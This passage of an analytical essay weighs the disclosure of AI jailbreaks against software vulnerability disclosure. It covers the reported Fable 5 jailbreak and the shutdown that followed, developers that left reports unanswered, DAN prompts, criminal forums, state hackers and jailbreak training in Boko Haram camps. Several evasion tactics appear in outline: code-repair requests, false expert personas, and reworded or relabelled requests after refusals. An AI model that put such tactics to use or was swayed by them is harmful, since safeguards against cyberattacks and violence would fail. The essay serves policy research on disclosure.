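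Part of the gain may come from vendors delaying fixes for bugs that other people report. Schoen suspects that vendors act faster on Project Zero's reports than on others, and the team acknowledges that some have put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. The team argues that everyone should set deadlines, so that vendors prioritize reports by danger and hire enough people to handle them. That may work for large companies, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project can't hire anyone.

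### Attacks before and after publication

Arora and colleagues also found that disclosure made attacks more frequent, though the frequency then fell over time. The largest study of the question is Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015). They compared flaws disclosed in full with flaws that the finder had first taken to the vendor or to security firms. They describe their data in LSE Business Review as 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's summary of the paper for a university course.

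After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the firms, and a firm not yet attacked was more likely to be attacked on any given day. The total number of attacks was about the same under both kinds of disclosure, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws started sooner but also ended sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham infer, without having observed it directly, that full disclosure also got defences in place earlier, so attackers gave up and moved on to other flaws. An earlier paper, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), found a slight fall in the total among 960 clients of a security company. The change in timing therefore looks solid, while the effect on volume is somewhere around zero.

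The researchers accounted for the known characteristics of each flaw, but the flaws were not randomly assigned to be posted immediately or reported to the vendor. People who post flaws immediately may find different kinds of flaws from people who report them to the vendor. If the flaws posted immediately are easier to exploit, attacks on them would start sooner even if how they were disclosed had no effect.

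Bilge and Dumitraş (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, studied what happens to a flaw while it is still secret. Zero-day attacks exploit flaws that nobody has publicly disclosed, which makes them hard to study as they happen. Bilge and Dumitraş therefore started with flaws that had already become public, identified malicious files that exploited them, and searched the download records of 11 million Windows computers for each file's first appearance. If a file appeared before the flaw was disclosed, a zero-day attack had occurred.

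The study found 18 zero-days, flaws that attackers had used before they became public, and 11 of them had not previously been identified as zero-days. Attackers had used each flaw for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a range of 19 days to 30 months. The true durations may be longer, because the records only began in 2008. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines studied. Once a flaw was public, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

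That last figure is a count of different malicious files, not of victims. Some of the files may be the same attack repackaged, although Bilge and Dumitraş doubt that this explains most of the increase. Their method also missed attacks that came through web pages, and about eight zero-days a year that Symantec's analysts had found by other means. They studied only flaws that attackers already had, so their findings don't show what happens when someone publishes a flaw that no attacker has found.

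Mitra and Ransbotham found no change in total attacks, while Bilge and Dumitraş found a rise of up to 100,000 times, but the two teams made different comparisons. Mitra and Ransbotham compared disclosure routes, and every flaw in their data eventually became public. Bilge and Dumitraş compared the time before a flaw became public with the time after. Both results are consistent with publicity attracting many attackers whichever route is used, and the route mainly affecting whether they arrive before or after the patch. This is the best argument in the software record for coordinated disclosure over full disclosure. The 312 days are an argument against permanent secrecy, because the few people under attack didn't know they needed protection.

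Project Zero disputes that publishing an unfixed flaw does much harm, and calls the short-term effect on attackers neutral. Its reports usually cover one of several flaws an attacker needs, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could have found another flaw to start from. The team gives no attack counts to support this argument, but it is plausible for the phones and browsers they mostly study. For the flaws that Bilge and Dumitraş followed, however, attackers had already built working attacks that other malware authors could reuse. A general description of a jailbreak is closer to a Project Zero report, while a ready-made prompt is closer to one of those working attacks.

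### From patch to exploitation

A patch protects users only once it reaches their computers, and until then it reveals the flaw to attackers. Project Zero has seen attackers study patches and quickly work out the full details, even when the vendor and researcher had withheld them. It therefore treats a public change to open-source code as roughly equivalent to disclosing the flaw.

Browser users can remain exposed in this way for weeks. According to Schoen's figures for 75 flaws in three open-source browsers and browser engines, developers took an average of 9 days to put a patch into the public code and another 37 days to ship it. For WebKit, the engine that every iPhone browser had to use, shipping took 61 days. Firefox's developers shortened the second step by deliberately holding back security patches until shortly before a release.

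The delay is longer when one company builds on another's code. A maker of phone chips may fix a driver months before phone makers pass the fix on. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial to shorten this delay (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now publishes the vendor's name, the product and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details. Companies that build on the product then know that a fix should be coming and can ask for it. Willis argued that this wouldn't help attackers, because everyone assumes that complex software has flaws. That argument is weaker now that anyone can ask an AI model to search a named product for flaws.

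Attackers have become much quicker. According to the security firm Mandiant, the average time from a patch to the first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Rapid7 (2026) reports that the number of newly disclosed serious flaws confirmed to have been exploited rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. The median time from a flaw's publication to its addition to the US government's list of exploited flaws also fell. Officials add a flaw after confirming an attack, so the attacks themselves came earlier. Better detection may explain some of the increase in exploited flaws, but probably not all of a doubling in one year.

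When attackers exploit flaws this quickly, withholding the details for 30 days after a fix is released protects users only from attackers who can't work out the flaw from the patch. Much of the recorded harm from software flaws probably occurs in this period, when a fix exists but most people haven't installed it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can avoid this delay almost entirely by updating the model for everyone at once, so publishing after a fix is safer for a jailbreak than for most software flaws, provided the fix works.

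### Embargoes when everyone has the same tools

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the finder and the vendor are probably the only ones who know about a flaw. On April 28, 2026, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for the cloud software OpenStack, asked on the oss-security mailing list whether this was still true. Researchers using AI were flooding his projects with reports. He wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) that he was tempted to assume others could easily find any flaw found with a language model, and to stop keeping such flaws under embargo.

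Stanley's second worry turned out to be weaker. Developers were using public chatbots to write fixes for secret flaws, and the companies behind the chatbots might train on those conversations and so reveal the flaws to other users. Greg Dahlman replied that the list allows an embargo of at most 14 days, far less than it takes to train a model. Stanley's colleagues estimated the delay at around six months, which is also longer than the 90-day embargo his own projects allow.

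The first worry got more support. Clemens Lang said that several groups using AI had independently reported the same flaw during an embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the main Linux maintainers, added that the kernel, the core of the operating system, was getting duplicate reports within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Willy Tarreau, another kernel maintainer, argued that embargoes now work against security because users stay exposed to anyone who happens to find the same problem. He had started releasing fixes promptly and leaving unnecessary detail out of the accompanying notes.

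These maintainers think that *q* in the earlier sum, the chance that attackers have the flaw anyway, is now close to one. Publishing then reduces exposure if it gets the flaw fixed sooner, and Stanley gave reasons to think it would. His team was struggling to handle so many reports in private and was breaking embargoes by accident, whereas a public report lets more of the community help with the fix. Duplicate reports are indirect evidence for a high *q*, because they come from people who chose to report. But attackers can use the same tools, and they don't tell the maintainers what they find.

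On May 6, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed a firm rule that any security bug found with ordinary AI tools should be public. Tarreau, who had seen up to three reports of the same issue within two days, mostly agreed. But he asked for an exception when a researcher had worked hard with the tool and found something others probably wouldn't. He admitted that most people who report bugs think their own work fits that description.

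The Linux kernel's documentation now says that anyone who finds a bug with AI help "must treat it as public". Torvalds pointed developers to it on May 17, writing that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Over two years, reports to the kernel's private security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle noted that the maintainers of three widely used DNS servers, which translate web addresses into numerical ones, seemed to be reaching the same view.

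Some people who report flaws object to handling them in public. One, posting as ROI AI, had sent OpenStack a dozen issues found with AI and said Stanley had not called any of them a duplicate or invalid. When the project made a serious one public, he called the project negligent and said he wouldn't have reported the issue if he had known this would happen. He also said he uses language models to search bug reports and code reviews for security details that engineers have accidentally revealed, and that public handling makes this much easier.

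Mitra and Ransbotham's data partly support his side. Full disclosure sped up attacks most in periods when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers prefer to strike when defenders are busy. The spring of 2026 was such a period. But the data are nearly twenty years old and come from a time when keeping flaws secret gave defenders a longer head start.

The case for dropping embargoes is strong for flaws that any standard tool finds in an afternoon, and weaker for those that take skill to find. Maintainers can't easily tell which kind they have when a report arrives. They can wait a few days to see whether someone else reports the same flaw, but that wait is itself a short embargo.

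OpenAI, which uses its own models to look for flaws in other people's software, started with the opposite default of keeping its reports private. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), issued seven months before Stanley's message, commits to no strict timetable and usually requires the vendor's consent before publication. OpenAI reserves the right to publish if attackers are already using the flaw or the vendor doesn't act. Without a fixed deadline, vendors aren't under the pressure that Project Zero credits for its results, and the flaw stays secret only until someone else finds it by running a similar model on the same code.

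## How do developers respond when a jailbreak becomes known?

Nobody keeps a public record of how long AI developers take to fix jailbreaks, as Project Zero does for the software flaws it reports. The evidence on how developers respond is a handful of cases that people chose to write about. These cases may make developers look less responsive than they are, because researchers probably complain about silence more often than they write up a quick fix. The best-documented case is also the least typical, because the US government forced the developer to respond.

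### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, which made Fable's safeguards very important. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The company warned at launch that someone would probably find one eventually.

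Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable that same week. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review their paper, summarises it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps. Anthropic adds that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weak points in code, as Kahn pointed out in *‘Fix this code’* (2026).

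*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up during a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

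At about 1 p.m. on Friday, according to a source at Anthropic, the government phoned the company and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

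### How bad was it?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account the next day. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks argued that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly treat a way of unlocking such a weapon as a minor problem. Fortune (2026) reported that officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate and had used export controls as a last resort. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated.

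Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. On the day of the order, it said that the government had offered only verbal evidence, that the flaws Fable had found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that no company could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall one. Anthropic also disputes the account of its refusal. Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to the company, who said that the first call contained no details and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

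Over the next two weeks the company tested its claim about other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no additional capability.

Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws, went further than Anthropic. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper, and in her view it described no bypass, because people who defend software need a model every day to repair flaws and test the repairs. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would only make the model worse for defenders. About 100 security professionals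 signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, though by her account her colleagues hadn't yet read the paper.

None of these judges was disinterested, since Anthropic ran the comparison with other models and chose Moussouris. According to Axios, an official said the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat", so asking her may have made things worse. Still, a government with access to the same models could easily check the comparison, and the officials who spoke to reporters offered no test results against it. The main reason for doubt is a claim, which Fox Business attributes to administration officials, that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. That would be a far more serious jailbreak than the one Moussouris read about. Anthropic's account covers only Amazon's report, and the other five companies' findings aren't public.

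The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. According to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, the White House also suspected that a group linked to China had got hold of Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

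### The fix and its price

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington for talks by Sunday, June 14, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Anthropic delivered something more modest, an improved safety classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. But the new classifier also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

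Moussouris was therefore wrong that nobody could block the technique, but she was right about who would be worse off once it was blocked. It is hard to say how much security improved in exchange for the extra false positives. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, tested the safeguards from before and after the change and considered both extraordinarily strong.

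On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back on July 1. *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the terms from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity.

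So a developer that runs its own model can block a technique within 18 days when it has to. But Amazon's paper was private, and nobody had published the jailbreak when the order came. Anthropic was responding to a government that had taken its best product off the market while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Few people who find a jailbreak can put that much pressure on a developer. The general idea became public a few days later, through Moussouris's post and the news coverage, but by then Fable was offline, so nobody could try it there.

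It's also unclear what Amazon's private report would have achieved alone, since the government stepped in within days. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a jailbreak that was also reported to developers that spring, with discouraging results. The researchers sent an account of it to Anthropic's safety address in April and again on May 20, but got no meaningful feedback. They then wrote to individual safety researchers whose addresses they had found on Anthropic's papers, and one answered. They also told OpenAI through a web form, and OpenAI thanked them and said it had passed the findings to the responsible teams.

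### Reports without an answer

The worst-sounding case of silence involves xAI (now SpaceXAI), the developer of the Grok models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that in October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the company's safety address. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is his own account, and xAI may have fixed the problem without writing back. But he had written to the right address, the one the company's bug bounty gives for problems with its models.

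Fire, Elbazis and colleagues at Ben Gurion University had much the same experience with several companies at once. In *Dark LLMs* (2025), they started from a jailbreak posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier and found that many leading models were still vulnerable to it. They developed it into a universal jailbreak that worked on nearly every model they tried, and reported this to several large developers. Some never replied, and others said that jailbreaks fell outside their bug bounties and suggested another channel. The paper shows that slow responses were common, but it doesn't name the companies or give a count.

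One possible reason is that some developers don't regard a jailbreak as a flaw to fix. Google says it excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme because they need long-term work across several disciplines. It directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a method. They also dispute Google's reasoning, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples. Anthropic's new classifier is some evidence for their view, although it targeted one narrow technique.

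Developers may also leave jailbreak reports unanswered to limit their legal liability. Legal scholars have warned that a developer that documents its model's risks creates a record that could later help someone sue it for negligence, and not replying to an email leaves less of a record. This incentive is plausible, but nobody has shown that it explains any particular failure to respond, and outsiders couldn't distinguish it from understaffing.

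### A jailbreak that outlived its model

Barton-Cooper's report to xAI was private, but public jailbreaks are not always harder to ignore, as the case of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, shows. On May 11, 2026, the safety research organisation FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, published *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a test of the company's new model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers first put dangerous requests to the model directly, on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and it refused all of them.

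The team then tried a jailbreak shared on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on the new model for every request in every subject, and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks took 45 and 150 minutes and did slightly worse, at 99.6%. The model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding under the public jailbreak.

FAR.AI treats this as a danger of open-weight models, whose downloaded copies DeepSeek can't patch. But FAR.AI ran all its tests through DeepSeek's own online service, where DeepSeek could have put a safety classifier in front of the model, as Anthropic did. The maker of an open-weight model also has one good opportunity to act on a published jailbreak, before it releases its next version. V4-Pro was a new model, and DeepSeek either didn't try to fix the jailbreak before releasing it or tried and failed. It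 isn't clear whether DeepSeek had noticed the jailbreak, which was public.

### How long published prompts keep working

Developers block some public jailbreaks, and did so even in the early days of ChatGPT. The best-known prompts of 2023 were versions of "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which users kept rewriting and sharing. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) compared successive versions and found that the older ones worked less often. The researchers attributed this to OpenAI having learned to recognise and ban them, but the newest version got past the restrictions in all 200 attempts.

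Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected prompts like these from online communities and ran them on successive versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT. One of the most effective had been online for over 240 days. Prompts from the major communities worked about equally well on the March and June 2023 versions. On the November version, about 71% of the prompts, including those that had worked best before, succeeded less than a tenth of the time.

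The researchers then put the blocked prompts in front of harmless questions, such as what one plus one makes, and the model still refused. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added a safeguard against the prompts themselves without announcing it. This fix is crude but affects few ordinary users, since hardly anyone needs a DAN prompt to ask a harmless question. Three prompts still worked more than 80% of the time, two from the chat platform Discord and one from a prompt-sharing site, all from the smaller communities in the study. OpenAI may have looked mainly at the popular sources, which would mean that publicity helps get jailbreaks fixed. But three prompts are too few to show this, and most others from the smaller communities had stopped working too.

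These studies suggest that a published prompt kept working for months in those years, but none of them is recent. Developers had few safety classifiers in 2023, and a company that can retrain one in under three weeks ought to respond faster now. DeepSeek's case shows that the slowest developers haven't become much faster.

### Who fixes, and why

Pressure explains these responses better than the danger of the jailbreak does. The jailbreak that got the most thorough response had, on Anthropic's evidence, given attackers almost nothing, while the one that got an automated reply had reportedly produced instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see the same pattern inside Anthropic. The government had intervened over cyber jailbreaks, and after the shutdown Anthropic opened a channel through which anyone can report such jailbreaks of Fable 5 and later publish them. Its programme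 for chemical and biological jailbreaks still requires confidentiality.

Developers also seem more responsive to people they already work with. FAR.AI tests models for several companies before release, and in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* it says that its work on GPT-5 and a benchmark it disclosed led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. So Google does respond to some outsiders. But even with FAR.AI, according to Gleave, developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act.

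How quickly a developer can respond also depends on what it has already built. Anthropic already ran classifiers in front of Fable and had people working on them, so it could train an improved one. A developer that relies on refusals trained into the model takes longer to respond. In July 2026, FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to break four leading models reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attempts, while Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Anthropic and OpenAI are also the only leading developers that, by Barton-Cooper and Gleave's count, offer any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

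With only four models, this pattern could be chance. The reporting channels probably didn't make the difference either, since companies that spend heavily on safeguards tend to have reporting channels too. And a model that resists one team's attempts may still be vulnerable to others, as another universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. But the pattern does suggest that developers vary widely in how prepared they are when a jailbreak is published, and that those best able to use it are already looking for jailbreaks themselves.

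### Does publicity shorten the exposure window?

Arora and colleagues found that software vendors patched publicly disclosed flaws sooner than undisclosed ones. There is no such comparison for jailbreaks. The DAN prompts show that developers eventually block popular jailbreaks, but the Reddit and DeepSeek cases show that a jailbreak can stay public for a long time with little response. These cases don't show how long the same jailbreaks would have kept working if nobody had published them.

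The example in the earlier calculation allowed 10 days for a fix after publication, but some models were still vulnerable to the Reddit jailbreak after at least 210 days. For those models, even if attackers had a 50% chance of already knowing the technique, publishing it would have been better than staying silent only if it would otherwise have gone unfixed for more than 420 days, about 14 months.

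Deciding whether to publish is harder when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because some developers take longer than others to fix it. Publishing might prompt one company to fix it in two weeks but leave another's models exposed for half a year, and the researcher can't publish to only one of them.

My-guess figures like these are a poor substitute for dates, and the dates are mostly missing.

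| Jailbreak | When it became public | When the developer learned of it | When a fix arrived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's, for Fable 5 | mid-June 2026, in outline | by June 12, 2026 | between June 12 and 30, 2026 |
| The one reused by Struppek and colleagues | during the time of DeepSeek-V3.2 | unknown | not by May 11, 2026 |
| Barton-Cooper's, for xAI | not known to be public | October 2025 | unknown |
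| The Reddit method tested by Fire and colleagues | over seven months before the test | unknown | not in time for the test, at many developers |
| Prompts tested by Shen and colleagues | various dates | unknown | mostly between June and November 2023 |

Even for Fable 5, Anthropic doesn't say when the new classifier was ready, so negotiation may account for some of those 18 days. In other cases, response times are missing because developers change their safeguards without announcing it, or because non-disclosure agreements in bug bounties keep both the jailbreaks and the fixes secret. Some researchers don't notify the developers, as in the case of *ADVERSA*, so there is no notification date to measure from.

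Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to publish how long each fix takes for each model. The clearinghouse would have to define what counts as a fix. OpenAI had dealt with the older DAN prompts while the newest one still worked every time. A developer could therefore report a short fix time for each prompt even though users always had one that worked. A useful record would show when the exact prompt stopped working, when simple variations of it stopped working, and how the false positive rate changed.

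Outsiders could collect part of this without anyone's cooperation by running the same public prompts against each company's service every week. For the early period, votes on a website called JailbreakChat are a rough substitute. From early 2023 to 2024, its users could vote prompts up when they worked and down when they failed, and change their votes later. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) treats the running total as a signal of how well each prompt was working. But votes also measure popularity, and people who have moved on to a newer prompt don't usually come back to report that the old one has stopped working.

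## Do attackers use published jailbreaks, and how much do they gain?

The people who voted on JailbreakChat were using published jailbreaks, but most of them were probably just curious. A jailbreak that stays public for months does harm only if someone dangerous uses it, it still works on a model they have access to, and the model gives them something they couldn't have got elsewhere. A fraudster who copies a prompt from a forum may find that it no longer works, or that it produces only what a search engine would have found.

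Nobody sees the full path from a published jailbreak to its use in a crime. Developers can see what people type into their models, but not where they found it. Researchers who read criminal forums see people sharing prompts, but seldom learn whether a crime followed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), both malicious actors and red teams have used a wide range of jailbreaks. Many leading models now resist most of those methods, though people keep finding new ones.

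### What people copy from open forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for discussions of AI. They found nearly 98,000 threads from the three years after ChatGPT came out and read about 3,200 of them closely. They later added a sample that runs to July 2026.

Criminals on these forums use public jailbreaks. They post methods for getting past the safeguards of ChatGPT and other mainstream models, and ask each other for new ones. Anyone can join the forums, so whatever appears there is published in a loose sense. But Hughes and colleagues don't trace where the prompts first came from, which could be Reddit, a research paper or another member.

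The prompts used to work better than they do now. In 2023, Shen and colleagues found that popular prompts lasted for months. Since late 2024, members have complained that working methods are hard to find and last a few days or a week. These recent figures come from complaints rather than measurements, and members with a good jailbreak have a reason to keep quiet, because posting it helps the developer block it. That bias matters less here than it usually would, because this section is only about published jailbreaks.

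Exact prompts also stop working sooner than the techniques behind them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research involving one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Professionals did that work, but anyone could have used the same techniques.

Some of the discussion on the forums has moved to open-weight models, where an old jailbreak never stops working. These models are slower and generally much weaker, and they need expensive hardware. These drawbacks may be shrinking, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability when FAR.AI jailbroke it.

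Hughes and colleagues saw no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack or built working tools with jailbroken models. Skilled members mostly used chatbots for ordinary programming, which needs no jailbreak. By mid-2026 the jailbreaks in circulation had become more elaborate, which the researchers take as a sign that developers' fixes were working. They conclude that even safeguards that are fairly easy to bypass add enough friction to limit large-scale misuse, though not enough to stop a determined attacker.

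The study covers only forums that anyone can join. Closed groups, and people who make serious money from hacking, may behave quite differently.

### Unlocked models for sale

Attackers can also buy access to chatbots supposedly unlocked or retrained for crime. Sellers have advertised these since 2023, and WormGPT is the best known. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access to these services but very little evidence that they had helped anyone. When people claiming to be the developers of one such service closed it, they wrote that anyone could do as well or better with ChatGPT and a well-known jailbreak. They added that their product ran on a small open-weight model.

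According to Google, the underground market for AI tools matured in 2025 and made it easier for less skilled and poorly funded criminals to get started. In February 2026, Google described an "underground jailbreak ecosystem" that included services such as Xanthorox, which is advertised as independent.

The two views rest partly on different evidence. Google looked at what sellers offered, while Hughes and colleagues also looked at what people said about the products. An advertisement shows that a seller expects customers, but this market is full of fraud. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their login details. Users' reports therefore deserve more weight than advertisements, at least on whether the tools work.

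The sale of fake nude pictures is the clearest example of a paid service that relies on missing or broken safeguards. In 2023 a forum member offered to make them from photographs of real women for a dollar each, with a discount for larger orders. Hughes and colleagues take such services as a sign that safeguards were stopping people who lacked the skill to make the pictures themselves. They suggest tracking the prices over time to measure how well safeguards work. Researchers could also use the prices to test the effect of publishing a jailbreak. If it lets anyone make such pictures, people should stop paying for them and the price should fall.

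### Hackers who make up their own

State-backed hackers seem to have little need for published jailbreaks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes groups linked to China and North Korea that used AI to look for software flaws. One group, which Google calls UNC2814, told Gemini that it was a security expert with a legitimate reason to ask. Google classes this as a simple jailbreak. It requires no published research and hardly any skill, and the group evidently improvised the details of the story to suit the task. Google calls these approaches "attempts", so they presumably didn't always work.

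The hackers did use other published material. Google saw some of them experimenting with a free plugin that contains records of over 85,000 past software flaws, collected by a Chinese bug bounty platform. The plugin helps a model find flaws it might otherwise miss, but it doesn't bypass the model's safeguards.

Google also reported the first previously unknown flaw that it believes criminals found and exploited with AI. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, but Google warned the software's maker and may have stopped them. This case is a serious exception to what Hughes and colleagues saw on the forums, where nobody gave a credible account of finding a new flaw with AI. Google is confident that the criminals used an AI model, though probably not Gemini. It isn't known whether they had to jailbreak the model.

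Anthropic's report covers hacking operations from December 2025 to August 2026. The attackers included Russian spies, Chinese-speaking students running an espionage operation, and several criminal groups. Many put a lot of effort into getting access to a model, either by stealing API keys (the codes that connect a paying customer's software to the model) or by buying access from resellers of stolen keys. Some used PentAGI, a free framework that lets AI agents carry out an attack step by step. In these cases the public tool that mattered was for organising the attack, and Anthropic doesn't credit a published jailbreak.

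When Claude refused, some users reworded the request. A Russian-speaking operator who ran propaganda in the Central African Republic asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The operator also had Claude score radio staff partly on their political loyalty. Claude objected, so the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scores. In a test for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, testers posing as a lone attacker also used only conversation and persuasion. They argue that public debate focuses too much on technical jailbreaks.

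The threat reports may understate the role of published jailbreaks. Naming a jailbreak that still works would publicise it, so a company's silence is weak evidence that attackers didn't use one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, but don't say where the jailbreaks came from. But a model may help hackers without any jailbreak, because much of what they ask for looks like ordinary security work, as Moussouris argued about Fable 5.

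Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may have prevented it, but both models were available for only part of the period, so attackers had less time to try.

### Lessons in a Boko Haram camp

The best evidence of jailbreaking by terrorists is a study of Boko Haram that Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published in July 2026. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises what they told her. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign jihadists came to the camps and taught selected commanders to prompt and jailbreak chatbots. One session drew 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts, and helped later when a model refused to answer. Both of the group's factions then formed their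 own AI teams, which had five to 20 members each, according to ASIS International.

The commanders therefore learned jailbreaking from teachers, and press accounts of the study don't report where the teachers learned it. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that Islamic State has offered such training since 2023. DAN prompts were widespread online that year, so a public source is plausible, but this is a guess. The fighters also had methods that needed no published jailbreak, such as deceptive prompting and the use of several accounts (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

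These methods worked at least some of the time. Juelich, quoted in ADF Magazine, writes that users got past "some safeguards". According to HSToday, former members considered refusals manageable. They asked a trainer for help when a model wouldn't answer, and switched to another account if a company blocked theirs. The study doesn't test whether these methods would work against the latest safeguards.

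The group's gain is harder to establish. Former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. Juelich didn't measure the gain, and she doesn't claim that AI enabled any attack the group couldn't have carried out without it. Her interviewees were also speaking from memory. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026. Some of what the former members asked for was general information that a chatbot might give to anyone.

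Most of these fighters are probably in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, able to use a jailbreak but unlikely to invent one. Trainers make that zone larger, because one person who can find and test public jailbreaks can supply whole camps. They also make the quick expiry of prompts less of an obstacle, since a commander whose prompt stops working can ask his trainer for another, where a forum member may give up.

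### Are academic attacks the main danger?

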